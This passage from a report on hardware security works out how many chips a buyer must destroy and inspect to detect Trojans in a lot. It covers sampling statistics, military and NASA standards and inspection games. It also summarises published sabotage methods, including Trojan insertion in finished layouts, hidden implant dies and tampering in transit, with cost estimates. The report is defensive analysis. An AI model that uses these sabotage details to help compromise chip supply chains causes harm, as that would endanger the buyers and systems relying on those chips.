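Five clean chips show, with 95% confidence, only that less than about 45% of the lot is bad. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 clean chips. Both figures assume that the inspection never misses a bad chip. If the misses are systematic and the detection probability s is below 95%, no sample is large enough to give 95% confidence.

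### The probability that this lot is sabotaged

Most buyers would rather know how likely their lot is to contain a Trojan. To work that out from a sample, they also need a prior, an estimate of that probability made before the inspection.

Suppose that the buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone altered ten of the 1,000 chips, and a 90% chance that the lot is clean. The odds of sabotage are then 0.1 to 0.9, or 0.111. A clean lot always gives a clean sample if analysts have cleared up any false alarms, so Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, takes a simple form:

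new odds = old odds × chance of a clean sample if the lot is sabotaged

If the buyer destroys five chips and a perfect inspection finds them all clean, the new odds of sabotage are 0.111 × 0.951, or about 0.106. This lowers the estimated probability from 10% to 9.6%. Ten clean chips would lower it to 9.1%, 100 to 3.7% and 200 to 1.2%. If the lot is sabotaged despite the clean sample, all the altered chips are still among those the buyer plans to use.

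The same five chips provide much stronger evidence against a Trojan that is in every chip. If the buyer's 10% is the probability of such a Trojan, a single clean chip lowers it to zero, provided that the inspection is perfect. If the method has an 80% chance of being able to reveal the Trojan, and otherwise would miss it in every chip, the first clean chip lowers the probability to 2.2%, and further clean chips do not lower it any more.

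A buyer may well fear both a Trojan in every chip and an attack that alters only ten. If each has a 5% chance and the inspection is again perfect, finding five clean chips lowers the total from 10% to 5.0%. Nearly all of the drop comes from ruling out the Trojan in every chip, and the estimated chance of ten altered chips hardly changes.

The weakness of this approach is the prior. The 10% used here is made up, because nobody has a record of how often factories sabotage chips. The method is still useful for working out how much a sample should change someone's mind. An official who starts at 1% and one who starts at 10% should both barely change their estimates after five clean chips if they are worried about ten altered ones.

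### Sample sizes in official rules

Armed forces and space agencies have cut up electronic parts for decades. The main American standard is MIL-STD-1580, the Department of Defense's *Destructive Physical Analysis for Electronic, Electromagnetic, and Electromechanical Parts*, which includes criteria for accepting or rejecting a sample's production lot. *Destructive Physical Analysis (DPA) of Electronic Components*, a primer by Lilani, Devaney and colleagues (2025), gives the standard's minimum sample as 2% of the lot or five units, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of 30. The primer recommends doubling the sample for parts from outside the military's lists of qualified products and manufacturers, and says that programs can approve smaller samples for expensive or scarce parts. In practice, the most common sample is one to five parts, depending on their cost.

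Space programs have used similar sample sizes. For the International Space Station, *SSQ 25000 Rev. B* (1996) required a sample of three parts or 1% of the lot, whichever was larger, up to a maximum of five. It allowed a sample of two for parts that cost more than $1,500. NASA's *S-311-M-70, Destructive Physical Analysis* allows smaller samples than MIL-STD-1580 because NASA's Goddard center buys in small lots.

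NASA's *LPR 5320.1 C*, the Langley center's rules on counterfeit parts, calls for a visual check and an X-ray of every part in a lot. The test for false markings uses 5% of the lot, with a minimum of two parts and a maximum of five, and the laboratory may reuse those parts for the destructive analysis that follows. Langley splits any delivery of more than 1,000 parts into smaller lots and samples each of those lots.

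Another family of rules starts from the percentage of bad units at which the buyer wants a lot rejected, called the lot tolerance percent defective. The US military specification for semiconductor devices, *MIL-PRF-19500P*, has a table of these plans. If the sample must contain no failures, the tester needs five units for a limit of 50% defective, 22 for 10%, 45 for 5% and 116 for 2%. The confidence is about 97% for the 50% limit and just over 90% for the other three. The number 22 also came up in the scoring of TRUST contractors, because the calculation is the same.

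The next table compares some of these samples. The third column applies to a large lot and the last to a lot of 1,000 chips with ten altered. Both assume that the inspection never misses an altered chip.

| Chips inspected | Where the number comes from | Bad share is below this, with 95% confidence | Chance of drawing an altered chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low end of common practice | 95% | 1.0% |
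| 5 | High end of common practice; Langley's maximum | 45% | 4.9% |
| 20 | MIL-STD-1580, for a lot of 1,000 | 14% | 18.4% |
| 22 | Tolerance table, 10% defective | 13% | 20.0% |
| 116 | Tolerance table, 2% defective | 2.5% | 71.0% |

### What the rules were designed for

Destructive physical analysis was designed to check materials, construction and workmanship, not to detect sabotage, for which its samples look far too small. Lilani and colleagues describe technicians pulling on the bond wires until they break, shearing the die off its base, and testing the gas inside sealed packages for moisture. Technicians also use an electron microscope, mainly to look for defects in the metal that come from batch processing. A fault in a process that treats a whole batch at once will probably affect many parts, so a few parts may be enough to reveal it.

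The basic sequence of tests does not include removing a chip's layers one by one and comparing them with a layout file, so its sensitivity to a small Trojan is close to zero, and a larger sample would not help. SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Delid/Decapsulation Physical Analysis Test Methods* (2016), an industry standard for opening suspect parts, warns against confusing its method with MIL-STD-1580, which it says is about quality.

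Even an ordinary defect does not always affect a whole lot. The primer gives gas readings for three parts from the same lot. The limit for water vapor is 5,000 parts per million. Two parts had less than 800, but the third had 15,758 and showed signs that outside air had leaked in. A laboratory that tested one part at random would have had a two in three chance of picking a good one.

The military's general specification for microcircuits also relies on chips being alike. In it, the US Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) sets sample sizes for tests of how well chips withstand radiation. For one of these tests, the tester can take 22 chips from an inspection lot, five from a wafer lot or two from each wafer, with no failures allowed. Fewer chips are enough from a single wafer because they went through the factory together and should respond to radiation in much the same way. Though reasonable for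 radiation, this assumption is a poor one for tampering, because an adversary may be able to alter some wafers and leave others alone.

The same rule lets the tester add 16 chips if one of the first 22 fails, and accept the lot if all 16 pass. The combined sample is then 38 chips with one failure allowed, which is what *MIL-PRF-19500P* requires for a limit of 10% defective. This is sound for radiation damage, but with a Trojan the tester could find an altered chip and still accept the lot.

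Ordinary quality control rules also assume a cooperative supplier. NIST, the US standards institute, explains in its statistics handbook that under Mil. Std. 105D, a widely used military sampling standard, the producer and the consumer agree on an acceptable level of quality, and both expect most lots to meet it. If there is evidence that the lots are getting worse, the consumer switches to a stricter plan. An adversary can avoid the stricter plan by supplying perfect lots for years, then alter the lot that matters.

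Standards against counterfeits come closer, since they assume that someone is cheating. SAE's AS6171 is the main one for electronic parts. According to PJLA's *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for assessing test laboratories, AS6171 takes its sampling plan from the military specification for microcircuits and allows no suspect parts. It has one plan for lots of more than 200 parts and another for smaller lots. If a part fails, the laboratory stops and tells the customer, who may decide to test more parts or the whole lot.

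One of the standard's optional methods is very close to the inspection described here. SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Design Recovery Test Methods* (2016) covers delayering a chip and photographing it with an electron or optical microscope. AS6171's counterpart to sensitivity is "counterfeit defect coverage," which CALCE (2022), a research center at the University of Maryland, describes as the average confidence of detecting the defects relevant to a type of part. An average can hide gaps in coverage, so the standard also has laboratories list the defects their tests cover poorly or not at all. Buyers worried about Trojans would benefit from a similar list.

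A small sample is more likely to expose a typical counterfeiter than a saboteur, who may need to tamper with only a few chips. Chakraborty and Forte, in *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*, cite an estimate that 80% to 90% of counterfeits are recycled chips, which are used parts sold as new. They also say that the usual detection methods cover recycled and re-marked chips well but tampered chips only partially. A dealer in recycled chips makes money on each one and so has a reason to put many of them in a lot, which gives a small sample a good chance of finding one.

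### Does sampling work against an opponent?

Some people think sampling is the wrong tool for this problem. Ed Gerck guessed on a cryptography mailing list in April 2008 that testing a random 5% would give adequate confidence. Metzger (2008), in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, replied, "Sampling will not work." Metzger argued that sampling theory assumes the events of interest are independent and randomly distributed, and that an opponent makes sure they are not.

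Gerck had proposed sampling both the chips and their outputs, and Metzger's reply is mostly about outputs. The reply is a good objection to electrical testing, because a malicious chip behaves normally almost all the time, but a weak one to taking a chip apart.

Sampling mostly still works when an adversary chooses where to put the altered chips, because the formula only needs the inspector's draw to be random. Suppose the adversary puts all ten altered chips at the end of a reel of 1,000. An inspector who takes the first five chips will never find one. An inspector who uses random numbers to pick five positions has a 4.9% chance of including an altered chip, the same as if the ten were scattered along the reel. The chance doesn't change because the same number of possible samples miss all ten altered chips, whichever positions the adversary picks.

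The draws don't need to be independent either. They are dependent because each one changes what is left in the lot, and the hypergeometric formula accounts for that.

The inspector must draw from the whole lot, and the adversary must not be able to predict the draw or swap chips after it. Langley's rules require picking parts randomly throughout the entire reel. If a laboratory takes whatever is easiest to reach, the formula does not apply, and Metzger would be correct in that case.

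Random drawing is also the best an inspector can do against a single altered chip that could be anywhere in the lot. If the laboratory destroys t of N chips, each chip's chance of being chosen is t/N on average. Any scheme that gives some chips a higher chance must give others a lower one, and an adversary who knows the scheme can alter one of those.

Metzger's remaining valid point is that the opponent chooses how many chips to alter. In a large lot, Gerck's 5% sample has a 95% chance of including an altered chip only if at least 59 chips were altered. Sampling 5% of a 1,000-chip lot means destroying 50 chips. At the earlier estimate of about €10,000 to photograph the bottom layer of a die 5 mm on a side, the microscope time alone would cost about €500,000. If the opponent had altered only one chip, it would still have a 95% chance of being among the 950 left over.

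## How a lot comes to hold only some altered chips

An adversary cannot always alter exactly one chip in a thousand. A factory prints every chip in a production run from the same masks, so a change made early enough appears in every chip. To alter only some chips, an adversary must change part of a mask, use extra masks, work on individual chips, or get access to the chips after they leave the factory.

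| Where the change enters | Chips altered | Evidence that it can be done |
|---|---|---|
| Layout file or mask set | Every chip | Researchers have built and tested such chips |
| One die position on a mask | The same small share of every wafer | Possible in principle |
| Replacement masks for some wafers | Every chip on those wafers | Researchers have proposed it |
| Edits to a finished chip | Single chips | Engineers do it to repair prototypes |
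| A second die added in packaging | Any number | Stacking dies is routine |
| Substitution or tampering in transit | Any number | Documented, for profit and for espionage |

### The layout file and the masks

The easiest change for a factory insider to make alters every chip. Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, designed a 65 nm chip with four encryption circuits and had a factory build it. Each circuit contained a Trojan that leaks the secret key through small changes in the chip's power use. They acted first as the customer and then as a saboteur with only the finished layout file and the factory's library of cells, which a foundry employee would have.

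The saboteur works out the gates from the layout, estimates the chip's speed and power use, and designs a Trojan small enough to fit. Design software has a feature for late repairs, called an engineering change order, that can replace filler cells with the Trojan's cells and wire them up without disturbing the rest of the design. One person can do all of this in a little over an hour. It costs the saboteur almost nothing because the customer is already paying for the masks. The attack worked on every chip the researchers tested.

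This weakens Villasenor's argument that a saboteur at the factory would first have to reconstruct the design. Perez and Pagliarini's saboteur only has to recognize one encryption circuit, and common ones have a regular structure that makes them stand out. But the researchers assumed the saboteur could find the circuit and did not test this on an unfamiliar chip.

A buyer would probably need to destroy only one chip to detect this attack. The Trojan is in every chip, and it replaces filler cells, the kind of change that Puschner and colleagues' software found every time.

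Dorschel and colleagues point out that someone can also alter the layout file or the masks on their way to the factory. Mask makers routinely edit masks to repair defects, adding or removing material to patch lines, the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang said in *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware*, a 2019 conference talk credited to him, Cross and Marble. Anyone with access to the repair step could use it to change a circuit.

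In slides from 2024, Huang sketched an example, which nobody has built, of how small such an edit could be. Some encryption circuits scramble data 14 times, using the same hardware each time. An edit to one part of the circuit could make only two of those rounds take effect. The chip would still decrypt what it had encrypted, and its timing and power use would look normal. Huang thought that changing only the vias might be enough, which could mean editing a single mask.

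### One position on a mask

A mask for small chips usually carries several copies of the die. The factory's printing machine exposes an area of up to 26 mm by 33 mm at a time and repeats the exposure across the wafer. This area has room for 30 copies of a die 5 mm on a side. If an adversary altered only one of the 30 copies on the mask, about 3.3% of the chips on every wafer would contain the Trojan, and the factory would not need extra masks.

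The other 29 copies make the change easier to notice, because mask inspectors can compare neighboring dies with one another (EEJournal, 2014). They can also compare the mask with the design data, which works with one die or several (*Die-to-database inspections of optical patterned masks*, 2023). The adversary would therefore have to control the mask inspection or make the edit after it. The chip's buyer normally has no part in that inspection and would have to trust whoever did it.

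This route is less useful for the most advanced chips because, according to EEJournal, their masks more often hold a single die. The largest AI processors nearly fill the exposure area, so an edit to the mask would affect every chip printed with it.

### Replacement masks for some wafers

An adversary who runs the factory could print most of the wafers with the customer's masks and a few with altered ones. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, expect a foundry to do this if the gain outweighs the cost of the extra masks. Their example is a batch of smart cards for logging in to bank accounts. A few altered cards could be worth a lot of money to the foundry, and a customer who took apart a few of the unaltered cards would find nothing wrong.

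The researchers did not demonstrate the attack. Their experiments tested a different way of finding Trojans, and they used FPGAs to imitate altered chips because FPGAs are quick to configure.

The cost depends on the manufacturing generation. Baas, in course slides from the University of California, Davis, quotes figures that AMD's chief technology officer gave in 2016. The table combines them with figures from SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* and from *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for a new kind of AI chip.

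| Generation | Cost of a full mask set | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 45 nm | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | SemiAnalysis |
| 28 nm | $2 million to $3 million | Baas; *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* |
| 14 or 16 nm | $4 million | Baas |
| 7 nm | $8 million to over $10 million | Baas; SemiAnalysis |
| 3 nm | About $40 million | SemiAnalysis |

These prices overstate the adversary's cost, because only the changed layers need new masks. By about the 7 nm generation, some mask sets had more than 100 masks, according to an industry panelist in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*. If a $10 million set has 100 masks, the average mask costs $100,000. Masks for the finest layers cost more. A mask for extreme ultraviolet light, which the newest factories use, costs about six times as much as an ordinary one, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert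 Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations*.

Suppose a lot of 1,000 chips comes from 25 wafers, 40 from each, and the adversary alters one wafer. Each of the 40 altered chips costs $250,000 if the adversary uses a full $10 million mask set, or $2,500 if it uses one $100,000 mask.

Using an extra mask on only some wafers would probably take more people than Perez and Pagliarini's attack. Somebody has to make the mask, get it into the factory, make sure the machines use it on the right wafers, and keep the factory's records from revealing the switch. This would be hard for a lone insider to arrange, but the factory's management could order it.

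### Chips altered one at a time

Once the wafers are finished, an adversary can alter as few chips as it likes. Engineers sometimes repair a prototype with a focused ion beam, which can cut a wire or lay down a new one. An adversary could use the same tool on a chip meant for a known target. But each chip takes skilled work, and the beam can't add transistors.

Ashok and colleagues write that nobody can insert a Trojan into a chip after fabrication and packaging. They are right that nobody can add transistors at that stage, but they probably overstate the case for rewiring. Perez and Pagliarini note that commercial chips typically contain spare cells for late repairs, and a saboteur could try to connect those.

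Adding a second die in the package is easier. Packaging plants do this every day, and Huang's talk cites memory cards, which contain at least two dies and sometimes 16 or more. A used machine for attaching the fine wires costs about $7,000. An operator programs the motion once, and the machine repeats it for each chip. On an X-ray taken from above, the only sign of the extra die may be a slightly longer wire.

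Margin Research's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) reports Huang's estimates that an implant attached with wires would cost in the low tens of thousands of dollars, and one for a package barely larger than the die would cost in the mid hundreds of thousands. The second implant is a very thin die hidden between the original chip and its solder balls, and Huang considers it nearly undetectable from outside. A laboratory that opens the package and takes the chip apart should notice either implant if it examines everything in the package and does not just compare the main die with the layout file.

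An adversary can also replace the whole chip. Huang estimated in 2024 that developing a modified network chip on an older process (about 65 nm) would cost less than $300,000. Working designs for such chips are cheap or free, and the fakes might even sell at a profit.

Some suppliers already substitute chips to make money. Huang once had 1,000 robot-controller boards built, and about 3% failed their tests. Every failed board had an FPGA with a small white rectangle where someone had removed the letters "ES", for "engineering sample", which mark a chip as not qualified for normal production. Distributors earn so little on each chip that replacing 3% of them with cheap ones could roughly double their profit. If Huang had taken apart five of the 1,000 chips, he would have had only a 14% chance of including a bad one.

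These chips were discovered because they failed, which a chip with a Trojan would not do. But the case still shows that a small share of a chip supply can be bad even if no one used a second mask.

Schneier (2019), in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust*, writes that the US National Security Agency subverted Cisco routers during shipping to the Syrian telephone company. The routers were finished equipment, but swapping chips in transit would have required the same access. Huang describes an even simpler method, in which an attacker buys a product, tampers with it, reseals it in its box and returns it to the seller, who may then sell it to the target.

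Many people have an opportunity to alter chips. *ZTEE*, an essay from the blockchain research organization Flashbots, says that as many as ten parties may handle a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery. In Huang's *Supply Chain Security Talk*, attacks on the supply chain range from those that take a penny and a few seconds to those that take hundreds of thousands of dollars and months of work.

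### Is partial alteration realistic?

A factory saboteur has good reasons to alter every chip. Doing so is cheaper, takes only one person, and ensures that the Trojan reaches whatever equipment the chips go into. Altering only a few wafers means paying for another mask, involving more accomplices and leaving a trail in the production records, and most of the altered chips may still end up somewhere unimportant. There appears to be no public case of a foundry altering only some wafers.

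But these costs would not stop the kind of state that Collins had in mind. Perez and Pagliarini cite an estimate of $15 billion to $20 billion for building a 3 nm production line, and a country with that much to spend could easily afford a few masks. It could also order a factory's managers to cooperate, and people who cooperate under orders are less likely to talk. The lack of a public case is also only weak evidence against such attacks, because a successful one would leave most of the chips clean.

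The argument from cost also applies only to changes made in the masks. The cost of adding a die to the package or swapping chips in a warehouse rises with each chip, so altering a few is cheaper than altering them all. A buyer whose chips are shipped under guard straight from the foundry can reasonably worry most about a Trojan in every chip, but one who buys through distributors should expect any tampering to affect only some of them.

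### Drawing by wafer and by die position

If an adversary altered one wafer in 25, then 4% of the lot is altered, and 25 chips drawn at random from the whole lot have a 64% chance of including an altered one:

1 − 0.96<sup>25</sup> ≈ 0.64

Drawing one chip from each of the 25 wafers guarantees that the sample includes a chip from the altered wafer, without destroying any more chips. This is stratified sampling, which means dividing a lot into groups and sampling each one.

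If the adversary altered one die position on the mask, each wafer contains a few altered chips, but drawing by wafer does not guarantee finding one. A chip picked at random from a wafer has a 1 in 30 chance of being altered, so 25 such draws would include an altered chip about 57% of the time. To be certain of including one, the laboratory needs a chip from each of the 30 positions on the mask.

Thirty chips can cover both cases if the buyer takes one chip from each position and spreads the sample over all 25 wafers, taking two chips from five of the wafers and one from each of the others. The table compares this method with two other ways of choosing 30 chips from a large lot. The comparison assumes that the inspection never misses an alteration.

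| How the buyer picks 30 chips | One wafer altered | One position altered on every wafer | One position altered on one wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole lot | 71% | 64% | 3.9% |
| One per position, all from one random wafer | 4% | 100% | 4% |
| One per position, spread over all wafers | 100% | 100% | 4% |

The last column shows an adversary's best reply, which is to make a replacement mask with one altered copy of the die and use it on a single wafer. One chip in 750 is then altered, and no way of arranging 30 draws gives much more than a 4% chance of including an altered chip.

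Stratifying is still worth doing because it requires no extra chips and barely lowers the chance of sampling an altered chip if the adversary altered chips one by one. Suppose a lot of 1,000 holds ten altered chips, each from a different wafer. A sample of 25 has about a 22% chance of including at least one of them, whether the buyer takes one chip from each wafer or draws from the whole lot. The buyer must still choose at random within each wafer and position.

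The guarantee for one altered wafer also requires every chip on that wafer to be altered, which a buyer can't take for granted.

Once a packaging plant has cut up the wafers and sealed the dies, a buyer cannot tell from the outside which wafer a chip came from. Some manufacturers store the wafer number and die position in the chip itself, and others keep records that link these details to the chip's serial number. Without such data, the buyer cannot sample wafer by wafer and can only draw from the whole lot.

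The records may also come from the factory the buyer distrusts. If the factory labeled the chips from the altered wafer as if they came from all 25 wafers, the chance of drawing an altered chip would fall back to about 64%. A buyer can avoid this by taking delivery of whole wafers, where each die's position is visible, and having a trusted firm cut and package them.

Distributors make tracing much harder because they may combine chips from several production runs and suppliers. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, describes opening a number of memory cards while tracing a bad batch. The cards were labeled with the same brand and capacity but contained many different chips. A buyer of such a mixture does not know how many wafers the chips came from or which chips came from the same wafer.

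### Who draws the sample and who keeps the rest

The buyer, or someone the buyer trusts, has to make the draw, because a supplier could pick clean chips.

The best time to draw the sample is after the last chance to tamper with the chips. A sample taken from the wafers cannot reveal a die added later in packaging or a chip swapped by a courier. But wafer numbers and die positions are easiest to establish at the factory. If the chips stay traceable through packaging, the buyer can get both advantages by drawing the sample when they arrive. Otherwise, it may be better to take part of the sample from the wafers and the rest from the packaged lot.

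After the sample is drawn, somebody has to guard the remaining chips. An inspection can take weeks or months, and an adversary who can reach the store during that time can replace clean chips with altered ones. The laboratory's report would still be accurate about the sample, but the sample would no longer represent the lot. The danger continues until the chips are in equipment, and to some extent afterwards.

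Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. In software, a user can nearly close the gap. Huang explains in the essay *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* that just before running a program, a computer can calculate its hash, a short code that changes completely if any part of the program changes. If the hash matches the one published by the program's reviewers, the user has exactly the program the reviewers approved.

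A chip has no hash, and the closest equivalent is to take it apart and look at every transistor, which destroys it. Huang also points out in the talk that where a check happens matters more than when. Checking a program a minute before running it is as good as checking it a second before, provided that it is the same copy. Destructive inspection can never meet this condition, because the chip that was inspected can't be used afterward.

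A chip can also be altered after an inspection that leaves it intact. One X-ray method can show individual transistors without damage, but it needs a light source the size of a building, so the chip has to be taken there. Unless the owner carries it both ways, couriers could tamper with it on the return trip.

Huang concludes that sampling is not good enough and that a user has to verify every piece of hardware, since one bad server in a thousand may be all an attacker needs. This is correct for an attack on a single chip. But Huang supports it by asking whether anyone would check the signatures on only a random sample of their software, which is a weak comparison because checking a signature takes almost no effort and leaves the software usable.

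### The Flashbots proposal

Flashbots works on systems in which many users entrust secrets to one chip in someone else's computer, whose owner they may distrust. The workshop notes *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* explain that the owner cannot just buy some spare chips and have them inspected, because the owner has to convince all the other users and might be working with the manufacturer.

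The notes outline a procedure that assumes inspection destroys the chip:

1. The manufacturer registers every chip in a batch on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can quietly change. It may also register some chips that it has altered on purpose, along with a sealed list of which ones they are.
2. A public source of random numbers selects the chips for inspection. Whistleblowers may nominate others if they put down a deposit.
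3. The inspectors publish their results. The manufacturer then opens the sealed list, which shows whether the inspectors caught the chips altered on purpose.
4. Buyers register, and random numbers decide which of the remaining chips each buyer gets.

Registration fixes the contents of the lot before anyone knows which chips the laboratory will destroy. The public random numbers let outsiders confirm that nobody rigged the draw. Random assignment stops the manufacturer from steering an altered chip to a chosen customer.

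The altered chips are there to catch inspectors who skip the work and report that everything is fine. They would also directly measure the inspection's sensitivity, at least to the kinds of change that the manufacturer made. But if the manufacturer alters ten of 1,000 chips and the laboratory destroys ten at random, there is a 90% chance that it gets none of the altered ones. It would be better to add them to the sample after the draw. Any left in the lot would have to be removed before step 4, or buyers would receive chips with known Trojans.

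The participants say they did not arrive at a protocol. Their main difficulty is verifying an inspector's report of a Trojan, because the inspection destroys the chip and a second inspector cannot examine it. Pictures of the chip cannot be tied to a particular registered chip, because the chip proves its identity with a secret key that no longer works once the chip is in pieces. A dishonest inspector could therefore frame a manufacturer, and a dishonest manufacturer could dismiss a true report as fake.

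The notes also leave two cases unresolved. An inspector may pass a chip that the manufacturer says it altered, in which case either could be at fault. Or an inspector may report a Trojan in a chip that is not on the list. The notes suggest holding inspections in public, as with some vote recounts, or marking chips so that even fragments can be identified. They also warn that having the manufacturer make altered chips could create new ways to attack the system.

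Flashbots' later essay avoids the problem of evidence by assuming an inspection method that leaves the chip intact. Inspectors receive randomly assigned chips and may have to put down a deposit. If one reports a Trojan, a second inspector checks the same chip. Some chips that passed are also inspected again, to discourage laziness. These repeat inspections are impossible if the first one destroys the chip. The essay doesn't explain how to settle disputes, and the procedure still depends on having enough honest inspectors.

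A buyer such as a defense ministry can skip much of this because it only has to convince itself. It can draw the sample, hire the laboratory and guard the remaining chips itself. The complete list made before the draw and the altered chips used to test the laboratory are the most useful parts to borrow.

### Arms control and AI chips

Arms-control researchers have suggested a similar draw for the instruments that inspectors would use to check nuclear warheads. The host country, which owns the warheads, does not want the instruments to reveal secrets, and the inspectors do not want false readings. One solution is for the host to supply several identical copies. The inspectors then randomly choose one to use and others to take apart. If the host has tampered with one of ten copies, and the inspectors use one and dismantle one, the bad copy is as likely to be exposed as to be used.

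*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the idea for agreements that rely on controls built into AI chips. Inspectors might have to examine the designs and confirm that a small number of randomly selected finished chips match them, possibly many times during a chip's development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also includes security features in AI chips as one of its six layers of verification, though that does not by itself require destroying a sample.

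Sampling may work better for finding chips made without the controls than for finding one sabotaged chip. A country that wanted to train a large AI system in secret would need thousands of chips without the controls. If it hid 10,000 of them in an output of one million, or 1% of the total, 299 random draws would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But the country could instead leave these chips out of its records and out of the stock that inspectors sample, so inspectors would also have to count what the factory makes. The first of the two AI reports proposes continuous monitoring of factories, including inventory audits, and describes it as feasible within a year.

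## How many chips an adversary would alter

The chance that a sample includes an altered chip depends on how many chips the adversary chooses to alter. The buyer can work out which number would best suit an adversary who knows the sampling rule, and judge the rule by how well it works when that many chips are altered.

### Inspection games

Arms-control researchers began to treat sampling this way in the early 1960s. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items, for example from an assembly line under a treaty limiting military production. Dresher pointed out that the other side might tamper with the items to make detection less likely.

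Mathematicians call this kind of problem an inspection game. In *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), an inspectorate with limited resources checks whether an operator follows certain rules. The operator may gain by breaking them and will hide any violation. Avenhaus and Krieger exclude ordinary quality control because it involves no strategic adversary.

In the simplest inspection games, whatever one side wins the other loses. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped that assumption and let the inspector announce in advance how it would randomize its inspections. The announcement reveals the odds of an inspection but not which items the inspector will pick. It is useful if the inspector mainly wants to deter violations, because an adversary must know about a risk to be deterred by it.

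### The formula for nuclear safeguards

The best-developed practical use of these ideas is the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) inspection of nuclear material. The agency starts with a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material an adversary would need for one bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kg, and for low-enriched uranium it is an amount containing 75 kg of uranium-235. The agency divides the significant quantity by the average content of an item and rounds up to get D, the smallest number of items the adversary would have to empty.

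The inspectors also set β, the chance they will accept of missing all D items. If they check n items out of N, the shortcut used for chips gives a probability of about (1 − n/N)<sup>D</sup> that all the emptied items escape. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives

n = N × (1 − β<sup>1/D</sup>)

In *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory training course, Geist (2017) describes a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. An adversary would have to empty 15 of them. For a 50% chance of detection, the IAEA's formula gives a sample of 4.5, so the inspectors check five assemblies. Krieger and Burr note in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the formula is an approximation. It works well here, since the exact chance of detection is 56% with five checks and 48% with four. The IAEA aims for a 90% chance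 of detection with plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and 50% with material that an adversary would have to process further.

A chip buyer can use the same formula, with D as the number of altered chips that an attack requires. If an attack on a lot of 1,000 needed 100 altered chips, destroying 23 would give a 90% chance of detection. If the attack needed only one, the buyer would have to destroy 900 for the same chance. The minimum number of altered chips depends on what the adversary wants to do, whereas physics sets the minimum for nuclear material.

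The safeguards formula also relies on a trade-off that does not apply to chips. An operator can remove all, some or very little of an item's contents. Inspectors need more precise measurements to detect smaller losses, but an operator who takes less from each item has to tamper with more items to divert the same amount. In one of Geist's examples, with 200 items of 5 kg each, the plan therefore calls for six rough measurements, three better ones and only one of the most precise kind. An adversary who makes a Trojan harder to see does not have to alter more chips, so a buyer cannot rely on so few of the most sensitive inspections.

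### If one altered chip is enough

The next three calculations are original to this report. They assume that the laboratory never misses an alteration in a chip it inspects, and that the buyer rejects the whole lot if the laboratory finds even one.

An adversary may need only one altered chip in service and not care where, for example because all the servers hold the same secret. Its best choice is then to alter just one chip. That chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − f, where f is the fraction of chips destroyed, or 95% if the buyer destroys 50 chips out of 1,000. If the adversary altered a second chip, the probability that both escape would be about 90%.

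### If the adversary wants as many as possible

An adversary who wants to disable equipment on a large scale may try to get as many altered chips into service as it can. If it alters a chips, they all go into service if the sample misses them, and none do if the buyer rejects the lot. The average number in service is therefore about

a × (1 − f)<sup>a</sup>

If the buyer destroys 1% of a large lot, altering 10 chips puts an average of nine into service, and altering 50 puts in 30. The average peaks at about 37, when the adversary alters 100 chips, and falls to 27 when 200 are altered. In general, if the buyer destroys a fraction f of the lot, the average peaks at about 0.37/f, when the number of altered chips, a, is close to 1/f. For a lot of only 1,000 chips, the exact formula gives a slightly lower peak of 35, with 90 altered.

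An adversary who alters 100 chips has a 37% chance of getting all of them into service and a 63% chance of losing them all, which averages to 37 chips. Sampling limits this kind of attack fairly well. Destroying 5% of the lot instead of 1% reduces the highest average the adversary can achieve from 37 chips to about seven.

### If the chip has to reach critical equipment

A buyer may use most of a lot in ordinary equipment and only a few chips in equipment worth attacking. Suppose that after sampling, the buyer picks m of the remaining chips at random for critical equipment. The adversary then needs the laboratory to miss every altered chip, and at least one of them has to be among the m. The probability of this is about

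(1 − f)<sup>a</sup> − (1 − f − m/N)<sup>a</sup>

The first term is the chance that the sample contains no altered chips. The second is the chance that neither the sample nor the critical equipment contains any, in which case the adversary fails.

For a lot of 1,000 with 50 chips destroyed and ten in critical equipment, the adversary does best by altering 18 chips:

0.95<sup>18</sup> − 0.94<sup>18</sup> ≈ 0.397 − 0.328 = 0.069

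The attack succeeds 6.9% of the time. The laboratory discovers it 61% of the time, and in the remaining 33% the altered chips all end up in ordinary equipment. The table gives the adversary's best attempt for other sample sizes, with the same lot and ten critical chips.

| Chips destroyed | Best number to alter | Chance of success | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 104 | 39% | 42% |
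| 10 | about 67 | 25% | 50% |
| 50 | 18 | 6.9% | 61% |
| 100 | 9 | 3.7% | 61% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 59% |
| 500 | 1 | 1.0% | 50% |

The size of the lot hardly affects these chances unless the buyer destroys a large part of it. With 50 chips destroyed and ten critical ones in a lot of 10,000, the adversary would alter about ten times as many chips and succeed 6.7% of the time. What matters is r, the number of chips destroyed for each critical one. In a large lot, the adversary's best chance is

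r<sup>r</sup> / (r + 1)<sup>r+1</sup>

This gives 25% when the two numbers are equal and 3.5% at ten to one.

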